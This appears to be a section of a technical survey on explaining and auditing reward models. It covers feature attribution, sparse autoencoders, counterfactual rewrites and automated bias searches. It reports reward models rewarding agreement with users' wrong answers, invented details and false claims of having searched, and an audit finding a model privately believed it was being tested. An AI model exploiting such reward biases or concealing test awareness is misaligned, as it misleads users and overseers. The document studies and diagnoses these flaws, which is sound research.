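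For responses from language models, the dimensions include conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. Together, the 15 dimensions cover 6.2% of the variation between responses in the embeddings, about a seventh of what the best possible 15 directions would cover. For moral dilemmas and films, ten dimensions cover 58% and 47% of what the best possible ten would. A model's usual reasons for preferring a response therefore leave out most of the ways responses differ. With coverage this low, the dimensions could miss many important preferences, but this doesn't prove that they do, because many of the differences they leave out may not matter to anyone.

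Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the named dimensions on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with 20 choices per person. Predictions based on these dimensions were 8.1 and 6.8 percentage points more accurate, respectively, than predictions based on the same number of random directions, and at least as accurate as predictions based on the directions that cover the most variation. With so few choices per person, a model's prior information about what usually matters improves predictions. It is less useful for a preference dataset with many thousands of labels. The researchers did not run the experiment on chatbot responses.

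Some participants could also correct what the model inferred about them, either by adjusting the strength of each inference or by approving or deleting it. With dilemmas, both methods improved predictions, one by 4.5 points and the other by 2.3. With films, adjusting the strengths added 2.6 points, but approving or deleting inferences did not help. Participants who approved or deleted them still preferred the resulting summaries of their taste and rated the predictions as more accurate.

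## Tracing a reward model's score to words and internal features

WIMHF explains annotators' choices without looking inside any reward model. A developer who has the reward model can also delete a word from a response, or change one of the model's internal numbers, and rerun the model to see how the score changes. Attribution means dividing a score among the parts that produced it, which can be words in the response or features inside the model.

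For an explanation based on an internal feature to be correct, the feature must affect the score and its name must describe what it responds to. Suppose that suppressing a feature named "polite tone" lowers the scores of polite responses. This shows that the feature affects the score, but it may respond only to exclamation marks. The two conditions need different tests, and the first is much easier to establish.

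### Dividing a score among words

The simplest word-level method removes one word or phrase at a time and records the change in score. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four versions of an answer:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| I think it was probably Mozart. | 0.4 |
| It was probably Mozart. | 0.5 |
| I think it was Mozart. | 0.6 |
| It was Mozart. | 1.6 |

Removing "I think" from the first version raises the score by 0.1, and removing "probably" raises it by 0.2. Removing both raises it by 1.2, far more than the 0.3 those separate effects add up to. Either hedge alone lowers the score almost as much as both together, so removing only one makes little difference.

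The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every order of removal. Removing "I think" adds 0.1 if it goes first and 1.0 if it goes second, an average of 0.55. For "probably", the average of 0.2 and 1.1 is 0.65. These averages add up to the full 1.2. The number of versions to score doubles with each extra phrase, and 20 phrases need over a million, so in practice researchers sample some of the orders.

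A gradient estimates how the score would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. It takes much less computation, because a single backward pass through the model covers the whole response. However, it can also understate the effect of the first hedge while the second is present.

Even a perfect division of the score among words would show only which words it came from, not why. A large negative value on "probably", for example, could mean that the model penalises hedging, adverbs or a casual tone.

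### Dividing a score among features

Sparse autoencoders can re-express a reward model's own internal state as a few active features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* introduces SARM, a reward model designed so that its score divides exactly among them. Its researchers cut a Llama 3 model off halfway through its layers, attached the encoder of an autoencoder there, and computed the score as a weighted sum:

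reward = sum over features of (activation × weight)

Here is an invented example with four features and two responses to a dangerous request:

| Feature | Weight | Activation in A | Contribution to A | Activation in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | −0.9 | 3 | −2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear steps | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Friendly closing | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
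| Total | | | −0.5 | | 1.6 |

B leads by 2.1, which gives it an 89% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. Harmful advice adds 2.7 points to the lead and refusal adds 0.9, while clear steps subtract 1.5. The friendly closing raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. It is therefore better to break down the gap between two responses' scores than a single score. Real sums are much longer than this one. The largest SARM has 65,536 features and keeps the 192 most active for each response.

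In an ordinary reward model, many layers lie between a feature and the score, so the score can't be split into an exact sum of feature contributions. Researchers instead set a feature to zero, run the remaining layers and record how much the score changes. When there are tens of thousands of features, they usually use gradients to make a shortlist, then set the shortlisted features to zero one at a time.

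An early experiment of this kind examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Some features lowered the score for web addresses, probably because of the preference data. In the 1,139 HH-RLHF pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response was rejected 940 times. Other features raised the score when a response added "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer. Suppressing the features usually closed only part of the gap in score, so other parts of the model contributed too. Features that were active on film titles and famous names also affected the score, but attempts to exploit them by editing the text failed. These features may have responded to items in a list instead.

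### Real effects, doubtful names

SARM's features affect the score by construction, so only their names are in doubt. GPT-4o wrote each name after reading text that activated the feature, and in the same reply it rated how consistent the examples were. That rating doesn't test whether the name predicts when the feature is active on new text. Some published examples fit their feature's name poorly. A feature named for ethical considerations is active on an offer to answer further questions, and one named for derogatory and offensive content is active on advice to live frugally and use aliases. The same sentence about reusable code is given as an example of both "calculations and programming" and "general advice".

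The researchers also picked the feature most associated with preferred responses to safety prompts and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely changed. This shows that the feature is active mostly on good responses to safety prompts, but a feature that detected apologies could produce the same result if safe responses usually contain apologies.

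Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an autoencoder on the internal states of reward models built for safety. They ranked its 16,384 features by

contrast = (activity in chosen − activity in rejected) / (activity in chosen + activity in rejected + C)

where C is the average total activity of a feature, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. If a feature's activity totals 900 in chosen responses and 300 in rejected ones, and C is 400, its contrast is 0.375. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the highest rating.

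On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time. However, the highest rating covers both unsafe content and refusals to produce it, so agreement on that rating doesn't establish which of the two a feature detects. The paper lists feature 11702, for instance, among the unsafe features, under the title "harmful or unsafe content", but both GPT-4o and a human described it as being about avoiding harm. In one example, the rejected response refuses on safety grounds to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The feature may therefore be more active in rejected responses because annotators disliked needless caution.

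Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels on 0.5% of the training data, and trained a new reward model. Its safety accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.9%, compared with 94.7% after random reversals, and its accuracy on ordinary chat did not fall. This shows that the features as a group can locate the data the model learns safety from, but it doesn't test how any one feature affects a score. To test that, the researchers multiplied one feature's activation by five. Scores for chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. They describe this test as preliminary.

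### Suppressing formatting features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, and a plain copy of each with the same wording. They ranked features by how strongly and consistently the markup activated them, without relying on the features' names, then set the top ten to zero in six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

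They measured the effect on a benchmark that varies the formatting of right and wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer had better formatting. It fell by 5.1 points when the right answer had better formatting and by 1.0 when the formatting matched. We would expect this pattern if the features carry a preference for formatting.

The edit also replaces the model's internal state with the autoencoder's approximation of it. That step alone changed scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Approximation error is unlikely to explain why accuracy rose in one condition and fell in the other, but it could partly explain how much accuracy changed.

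The features' automatic names, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for a public database, mostly miss the formatting:

| What activates the feature, according to the researchers | Automatic name |
|---|---|
| Double asterisks that mark bold type | Sections highlighting key features or attributes |
| Markers for bold and italics | Data structures and functions used in programming |
| Headings and code blocks | Software installation and usage instructions |

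A developer who trusted the second name would wrongly conclude that the reward model favours programming content. The mistake is understandable, because technical documents use a lot of markup, so technical content and markup appear together when a model is given only the most active passages. The plain copies make it possible to separate the effect of the markup from that of the content.

Even "formatting" only partly describes some of these features. The researchers took the ten features they had found in one reward model, Skywork, and suppressed them in another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy on answers with matching formatting fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, whereas suppressing the features chosen for Tulu itself had lowered it by only 0.2 points. Tulu evidently used some of Skywork's formatting features to judge content. Researchers therefore have to measure a feature's effect separately in each reward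 model, even if the models share an architecture and the feature has the same label.

### What a test of a name can establish

The usual test gives a language model the feature's name and some passages with certain words marked. The model has to determine whether the marks show where the feature was active. Like fidelity, the score measures how well the name predicts where the feature is active.

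Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized parameters. The random copies had learned nothing, yet their features often received scores similar to those of the trained models' features, especially in the larger models. The random copies' features tended to respond to a single word or word fragment, which made them easy to name correctly. A feature can therefore be trivial even if its name gets a high score.

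A related check randomises parts of the autoencoder instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept those parts at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. The names of the resulting features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training. On a test of precise edits to the model, the partly trained autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So neither a good name score nor a successful edit shows that the autoencoder has found the units the model uses.

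Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth type, which SARM and SAFER use, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common features. If real reward models are similar, a list of features will tend to leave out rare preferences, even if the features it includes are named accurately.

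None of these comparisons used a reward model, but they are easy to repeat on one. A developer can run the name test on both the reward model and a randomised copy of it, and count only the amount by which the real model scores higher. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features which recur when the autoencoder is retrained have better name scores, and that their names more often describe how words function in context. But recurrence doesn't prove that a name is right, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

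That survey favours testing a feature's name on new examples, including hard negatives, which seem to have the named attribute but don't. For a feature named "refuses harmful requests", these would include refusals of harmless requests and answers that discuss a danger but still help with it. Such examples could have shown whether SAFER's feature 11702 responds to harm or to caution.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

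Developers can also start with a known bias and look for it inside the model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model based on DeBERTa. To find a direction for hedging, they took answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", averaged the model's final internal state over each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then removed that direction from the state h of every response:

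edited h = h − (p · h) p

Here p is the direction, scaled to length 1, and p · h is how far the state lies along it. If the score is a weighted sum of the final state, the edit works like deleting one row from the SARM table. For example, if a response lies 3 units along the hedging direction and each unit lowers the score by 0.4, the edit raises its score by 1.2.

| Bias | Before the edit | Result of the edit |
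|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them, even when correct | Bias fell |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | Bias fell in all five models |
| Position | Results varied by 2–28% with the position of an option | Bias fell in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases | No reduction without other costs |

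The agreement test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer doesn't explain the result. When the user's suggestion was correct, the models agreed with it 60% to nearly 100% of the time. The edit could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without reducing useful agreement or causing other harm.

Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to writing style as resistant. Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of a particular language model, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They argue that this signal is mixed with content and can come from several sources that depend on the prompt.

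A reward model can reward agreement with the user even though no single feature corresponds to agreement. If the direction for agreement also carries information about which answer is correct, "agreement" describes it only partly, and the score attributed to it overstates the bias. The bias may also be spread over several features. Each will then look minor, and an explanation that lists only the largest contributions could omit the bias. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a bias is absent.

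A successful edit also does not show that a direction carries only the bias. The researchers measured the correlation between reward models' preference for confident statements and the correctness of the answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model had been scoring confidence sensibly, and the edit removed useful information. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by at most 0.8 points after the edits for length, position and uncertainty, so most of the damage would not have been visible there.

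These results also qualify the conclusion in *SteerRM* that effective debiasing requires sparse features. Sun and colleagues based it partly on a test in which accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% after they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers. But they subtracted the same amount from every response at several layers, even if the response had no formatting. Fein and colleagues removed only as much of the direction as each response contained, and only at the end, and the model kept most of its accuracy. How a direction is removed may therefore matter as much as how it is found.

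### Translating internal activity into sentences

A newer method explains internal states without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

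A description can express more than a short feature name, but training only rewards it for helping the second copy rebuild the state, not explicitly for being faithful. The title of a critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), expresses the worry that a description might identify a state well enough to rebuild it without explaining the model's behaviour. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal state.

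Even an accurate translation would not show what affects a reward model's score. For example, the method can reveal a user's occupation when the conversation implies it, but the reward model may represent the occupation and still give the same score whatever the occupation is. To find out, a developer would have to change the occupation and score the response again.

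## Testing an explanation by editing the response

Two versions of a response form a counterfactual pair if they differ, as nearly as possible, in one attribute only. The average difference between their scores, over many pairs, is the attribute's effect:

effect = average of (score of the version with the attribute − score of the version without it)

This formula can distinguish "prefers headings" from "prefers longer answers" for the invented reward model that favours only headings. If headings are worth 1 point, the longer response scores 1 point more in the 90 pairs where it has the headings and 1 point less in the other 10. A developer who only compared existing responses would therefore estimate the effect of length as (90 − 10) / 100, or +0.8. Editing the responses gives the correct effects of 0 for length and +1 for headings.

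The result also depends on which responses the developer edits. In the earlier example about Mozart, a second hedge lowers the score much less than the first. To test whether a new habit could raise a policy's scores, the developer should add that habit to responses that lack it, preferably ones the policy wrote.

### Edits that flip a preference

An early version of the test looked for flipped preferences instead of average effects. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) took pairs of responses that a reward model had already ranked and had a language model rewrite them along 15 attributes chosen in advance, such as correctness and clarity. They then checked whether each rewrite reversed the ranking (a counterfactual) or left it unchanged (a semifactual). If rewrites for clarity often reverse the ranking, the reward model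 is probably sensitive to clarity, at least in responses like these.

Whether an edit flips a ranking depends on the original score gap as well as on the attribute edited. If two responses are 3 points apart, removing an attribute worth 1 point won't flip the ranking, but a trivial change can flip a near tie. Damaging a response is also easier than improving it. Jiang and colleagues found that random edits to the preferred response flipped the ranking far more often than random edits to the rejected one. An attribute's flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for random edits to the same response.

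Another problem was that the instructions asked the rewriter to make the response better or worse overall. A rewrite meant to reduce clarity could have made the response less accurate too, so a flip would not show which change caused it.

### Rewriting twice

Even a rewriter with narrow instructions can change more than it should. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives 0.6 points for polished prose, and the rewriter tidies everything it touches. Here is what happens to a short, rough answer:

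| Version | Length | Prose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Short | Rough | 1.0 |
| Rewritten to be longer | Long | Polished | 1.6 |
| Rewritten again to be shorter | Short | Polished | 1.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a false effect of +0.6 for length. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0, because both are polished.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposed this second comparison and tested it on a question with a known answer. The researchers took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o was told to make it begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel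 again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes an opening vowel look 2 points worse, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Over the whole dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The same thing happens with ordinary text. Reber and colleagues print excerpts from eight randomly chosen Reddit answers, which GPT-4o made longer or shorter and then changed back. GPT-4o also corrected errors along the way, changing "ssd's" to "SSDs" and "form heating" to "from heating". With single rewriting, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average (scores run from about 0.08 to 0.17). With double rewriting, it scores higher in five of the eight, and the average advantage is only 0.002.

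Eight answers are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the full results also show much smaller effects of length than a comparison of existing responses does. The researchers suggest that the supposed bias of reward models towards length may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. The correction is also cheap, since two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

Double rewriting relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same, on average, whether it adds or removes the attribute, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's own effect. The first assumption can fail. In one example, GPT-4o had to rewrite a positive answer about a criminal justice degree in a negative tone. It changed what the degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do, and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the positive tone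 and raised the score to 0.109. Double rewriting attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to tone, but the negative version is also false, and that may have lowered its score instead.

Some attributes don't suit the response being edited. For example, when GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". It is therefore worth reading some of the pairs before trusting the average.

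Rewriting can also change a score just by replacing one writer's style with another's, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. Comparing two rewrites by the same model should remove most of this effect. Wang and colleagues, who use counterfactual pairs to search for new biases, instead use rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and tell them to make minimal edits without changing the length much. An effect that appears with all three rewriters is less likely to come from one model's habits, but all three may share a habit, such as correcting typos. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that a rewrite changes only the intended attribute.

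### Edits chosen in advance

A developer can also use a standard set of edits to audit many reward models. *Reward Auditor* uses ten edits, five of which change the prompt, for example by adding typos or a meaningless web link. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown formatting, translating the text, or combining translation with extra length and Markdown. For each pair of responses in which the better one is known, the method calculates the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the better response before and after the edit.

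To test whether an average drop could be due to chance, the method randomly reverses the signs of some pairs' changes, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If the edit has no systematic effect, the real average should look like the recalculated ones. The method also adjusts for the number of edits tested, using a variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The researchers audited 26 reward models on chat questions. Translation significantly lowered the probability of choosing the better response for 22 models, synonyms for 20, Markdown for nine and extra length for four. Adding a meaningless Twitter username to the prompt, an edit few explainers would propose, did so for 12.

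These results don't show whether a reward model rewards an attribute, because they depend only on the gap between two responses' scores. If adding Markdown to both responses raised each score by 1 point, the gap would stay the same and the audit would show no problem, but a policy could still gain a point by using Markdown. So a reward model can pass the Markdown test even if "prefers Markdown" is a faithful explanation of its scores.

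The researchers also used ten of the reward models to train two policies each, one in normal conditions and one with the edits present. The policy trained with the edits lost to the other more often when the reward model had done worse in the audit, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The researchers had picked five reward models with good audit results and five with poor ones, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would across a typical set.

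### Explaining single pairs

A fixed set of edits can't explain why one particular response beat another for a reason that isn't in the set. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, let the explainer propose its own reasons. It reads two responses that a reward model has scored and writes short statements of what the higher-scored one does more, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." The test of each statement has three steps:

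1. **Check.** A language model decides whether the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the other. It also marks the phrases that show it.
2. **ADD.** A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, or strengthens it there. The score should rise.
3. **REMOVE.** The rewriter removes or weakens the behaviour in the higher-scored response. The score should fall.

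In one example, the user asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1, and both responses are wrong. One works through steps to reach 24 and scores 4.8, while the other just states 4 and scores 2.4. The explanation given for the difference is that the first response has a step-by-step solution. Adding steps to the second response raises its score by 1.3, and removing them from the first lowers its score by 3.6, as the explanation predicts. The explanation also reveals a problem with the reward model, which rewards worked steps even when they lead to a wrong answer.

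The researchers used the results of such tests to train the explainer. It first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. It then wrote several sets of explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and the researchers trained it to prefer those that passed both edits over an equal number that did not. The trained explainer can explain a new pair in one step, without any edits. (The researchers also use its explanations to repair reward models.)

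They tested it on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. In a separate test, a language model read one explanation and both responses, then decided which response should score higher based on that explanation alone. The table compares GPT-4o with a trained explainer based on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

| Reward model | Explainer | Points to the higher-scored response | Passes ADD | Passes REMOVE | Passes both |
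|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | GPT-4o | 75% | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| FsfairX | Trained | 92% | 65% | 59% | 48% |
| Skywork | GPT-4o | 79% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Skywork | Trained | 86% | 59% | 52% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | GPT-4o | 77% | 49% | 47% | 38% |
| RM-Mistral | Trained | 87% | 56% | 53% | 43% |

GPT-4o's explanations usually point to the right response but pass both edits only 35% to 38% of the time, so someone who checked them only against the reward model's existing choices would trust them far too much. Trained explainers did better, passing both edits 38% to 48% of the time across the three reward models and three explainer sizes, but that is still too low to rely on a single explanation. The improvement does not seem to be luck. When He and colleagues repeated the training three times for RM-Mistral, the explainer beat GPT-4o by 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points each time.

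They also tested the 15 attributes from Jiang and colleagues, with GPT-4o choosing three for each pair. Only 19% to 23% passed both edits. Part of the reason may be that a bulleted list is much easier to add with a small local edit than "correctness" is.

### What a pass is worth

An explanation passes if both scores move in the right direction, by any amount. In another published pair, the user asks why waves are always on land. One response corrects the false premise and scores 4.625, and the other accepts it and scores −4.156. The explanation is that the first response invites the user to specify the type of wave. Removing the invitation lowers that response's score to 4.312, so the explanation passes, but the drop of 0.313 is less than 4% of the gap between the responses. The difference in accuracy probably affects the scores much more.

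Adding the invitation to the other response raises its score by 2.468, or 28% of the gap. But the rewriter also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon, which could explain some of the increase. In a third pair, the ADD edit is meant to mention the source of the information, but it also corrects "FM system" to "FM systems", even though the instructions prohibited fixing mistakes. Language models gave such edits average scores of 9.2 to 9.6 out of 10 for changing only what was intended, so an edit can have side effects despite a high rating.

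GPT-5.4-mini made the edits during training and GPT-5-mini made them in the final test, so the explainer could not have improved its results just by learning the quirks of the model that tested it. However, both models come from OpenAI and may share habits. If both tend to add useful information whenever they "provide context", training will favour explanations about context, whether or not context itself affects the reward. Repeating the test with a rewriter from another company would help check for this.

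He and colleagues do not report how often random explanations would pass. They did make random edits, but only to compare the quality of the editing. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% of explanations would pass both tests by luck. With real edits, the rate could be very different. If the rewriter usually improves whatever it edits, explanations might pass ADD 80% of the time and REMOVE 20%, so 16% would pass both. If additions usually raise the score and deletions usually lower it, explanations might pass each test 80% of the time, and 64% would pass both. A developer can measure the chance pass rate by adding and deleting sentences unrelated to the explanation.

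Some of the improvement from training also has little to do with finding what affects the reward. The published percentages fit totals of about 900, which is every explanation for every pair. They therefore seem to include explanations that pointed to the wrong response or to neither, few of which could pass. If every explanation that passed both edits also pointed to the higher-scored response, then among the explanations that pointed to that response, 44% to 50% of GPT-4o's passed both edits, compared with 46% to 53% of the trained explainers'. On this estimate, training mostly taught the explainers to describe real differences between the responses, and did much less to teach them which differences affect the score.

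### What a failed edit can mean

All the example pairs that He and colleagues publish pass both edits, so this example of one that does not is invented. A user asks how long cooked rice keeps, and the explanation of the scores is "warns about a safety risk".

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-scored response | About four days. | 0.9 |
| After ADD | About four days. Never eat rice that has sat out overnight. | 1.7 |
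| Higher-scored response | Up to four days in the fridge. Cool it within an hour, because some bacteria survive cooking. Never eat rice that has sat out overnight. | 2.4 |
| After REMOVE | Up to four days in the fridge. Cool it within an hour, because some bacteria survive cooking. | 2.5 |

ADD succeeds because the score rises by 0.8, but REMOVE fails because the score rises by 0.1 when it should fall. However, the edited response still warns about bacteria, so the rewriter has not removed the attribute. If deleting that warning too lowered the score to 1.6, this would suggest that one warning is enough to raise the score and that the explanation is faithful.

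If the score barely changed, we would have to ask why ADD succeeded. The extra sentence added a warning, but it also made a very short answer longer and more informative. To separate these possibilities, we could instead add a sentence about storing rice in a sealed container. If that also raised the score by 0.8, the reward model would probably be rewarding extra detail, and "warns about a safety risk" would be the wrong explanation.

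The rewriter's polishing can also make a faithful explanation fail. Suppose an attribute adds 0.3 points to the score and the polishing adds 0.6 to any response. ADD raises the score by 0.9 and passes. REMOVE should lower the score but raises it by 0.3 (−0.3 + 0.6), so it fails. If the rewriter then puts the attribute back without changing anything else, the score rises by another 0.3, which is the correct effect. He and colleagues compare each edited response with the original, so double rewriting would be a useful addition to their method.

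Sometimes a small edit isn't possible, because the attribute is a tone or level of detail that runs through the whole response. He et al. let the rewriter return nothing in such cases. A report should count these cases separately from edits that moved the score the wrong way, since a missing edit is not evidence against the explanation.

### From single pairs to general statements

Passing the test on one pair does not establish a general preference. He and colleagues grouped their explanations of 100 pairs and had language models summarise them as 15 statements about RM-Mistral. One statement is that the reward model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, and another is that it favours answers that go beyond the question to give background and wider implications.

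Both statements could be correct for different prompts. To find out, a developer would have to measure each attribute's effect separately for each type of prompt.

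## Searching for preferences that an explanation left out

A developer can edit responses to show that a statement in the explanation is wrong, but if the explanation omits a preference, the developer doesn't know what to edit. An explanation that correctly describes ten preferences will pass every such test even if the reward model has two hundred.

Predictive accuracy gives some warning, as it did for Movva and colleagues' features on HH-RLHF, but it gives no clue to what is missing.

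### What a sample fails to show

Explainers usually get their ideas from a sample of responses. Suppose an attribute appears in 1% of responses. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains no example of it is

0.99^100 = 0.366

or about 37%. A developer needs 299 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the attribute even once. One example rarely suggests a pattern, and the chance of getting three or more in a sample of 100 is only about 8%. For a 95% chance of three examples, the sample has to grow to about 630.

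A rare attribute can still matter a lot, because training changes how often the policy uses it. Suppose the attribute adds 1 point to the reward of any response, the penalty constant λ is 0.2, and training finds the best possible policy for that penalty. The odds that a response has the attribute then rise by a factor of e^(1/0.2), or about 148, so an attribute that appeared in 1% of responses before training appears in 60% afterward.

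When Arcuschin and colleagues searched for hidden factors in decisions about applicants, the model that proposed possible factors read only 30 applications per task, or 1–2% of the data. A random sample of 30 would have a 74% chance of missing an attribute found in 1% of applications. To get a more varied sample, the researchers sorted the applications into ten groups by meaning and took three from each.

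A reader of their results could also easily mistake an untested attribute for an unimportant one. In their tables, "n.s." can mean either that an attribute had no significant effect on a model's decisions or that it went untested on that model because the proposing model had not suggested it.

Even a search that tests many candidates and finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features, such as length and the number of list items, that separate better from worse responses in a reward-model benchmark. In the part of the benchmark about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived testing. Either surface features don't matter there, or the search couldn't express the ones that do.

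### Proposing attributes, testing them and varying the best

Wang and colleagues built a search specifically for reward models. They wrote 20 topics, such as how-to guides and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate user prompts for each. The search then works through one topic at a time:

1. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their responses.
2. An explainer reads several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that might account for the order. The researchers reverse the scores, so the best-rewarded responses look like the worst, which encourages the explainer to name faults. They also don't mention reward-model biases, in case it repeats the ones it has read about.
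3. A language model groups proposals with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, leaving about 64.
4. A rewriter makes counterfactual pairs for each attribute. The search measures the average change in reward, and how often an LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the version with the attribute.
5. The search keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model then writes four variations on each, and these go back to step 4.

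After five rounds and about 320 attributes, the search tests the final ten on new prompts with three rewriters. An attribute passes if it raises the reward but the judge disfavors it, and both effects are significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers then manually remove duplicates and any attributes that people wouldn't mind.

For Skywork-V2-8B, this left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They included ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and adding brief definitions in brackets to answers about consciousness. A final test on unseen prompts required a significant result with at least two of the three rewriters, and 10 of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge.

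A candidate could fail this last test just because the judge did not clearly dislike it, and still correctly describe what the reward model rewards. The search therefore cannot give a complete explanation, even in principle, because it discards any preference that the judge shares with the reward model, including a preference for accuracy and any fault they have in common. A developer who wants a complete explanation could select candidates without the judge and decide afterwards which preferences are unwanted.

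Some of the published pairs also have more than one possible explanation. One candidate preference is that, when a user asks for help with unethical behaviour, the response describes the mistakes that get people caught. In one pair, the original response is a five-word refusal to help someone sneak into a concert. The rewriter was told to keep the length about the same, but it added 24 words on mistakes such as acting nervously. If the score rose, the reward model may simply give longer refusals higher scores than bare ones. Adding 24 words about where to find cheap tickets instead would help to separate these explanations.

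### From one typo to triple spacing

The strangest finding was that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to a response with three spaces between words instead of one. The search found this preference in answers about politics, starting from a single sampled response that contained a typo. The table shows how the idea developed over successive rounds.

| Attribute | Effect on reward | Judge prefers the version with it |
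|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The original idea was wrong, since typos lowered the reward, and the first variation lowered it further. Both probably survived because the judge rated them so poorly, which the selection favors along with a high reward. A search that kept only attributes that raised the reward would have dropped this line two rounds before it succeeded.

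A larger sample would not have helped either, because triple spacing appeared in 0.0% of the original responses. To find a preference like this, researchers have to create text that the sampled models don't write. The researchers later tested triple spacing on all 20 topics and found that the preference was common for conversational prompts but not universal.

The same reasoning suggests that several rounds of variation should work better than one large batch of guesses. Wang and colleagues compared five rounds, three rounds and one, with 320 attributes each time. Five rounds did best and one did worst, but they ran each version only once, so the ranking could be partly luck.

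The search can also stop at a description that is too narrow. In answers about made-up events, it found the preference for quotations attributed to officials, but the researchers themselves had to write the broader attribute, invented detail of any kind.

Another candidate attribute from the same topic, pretending to have run a search and reporting what it found, was already a clue to the broader preference because it is also a form of invention. It is therefore worth looking for what the candidates from one topic have in common and testing that as a new attribute.

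### What the recall test measured

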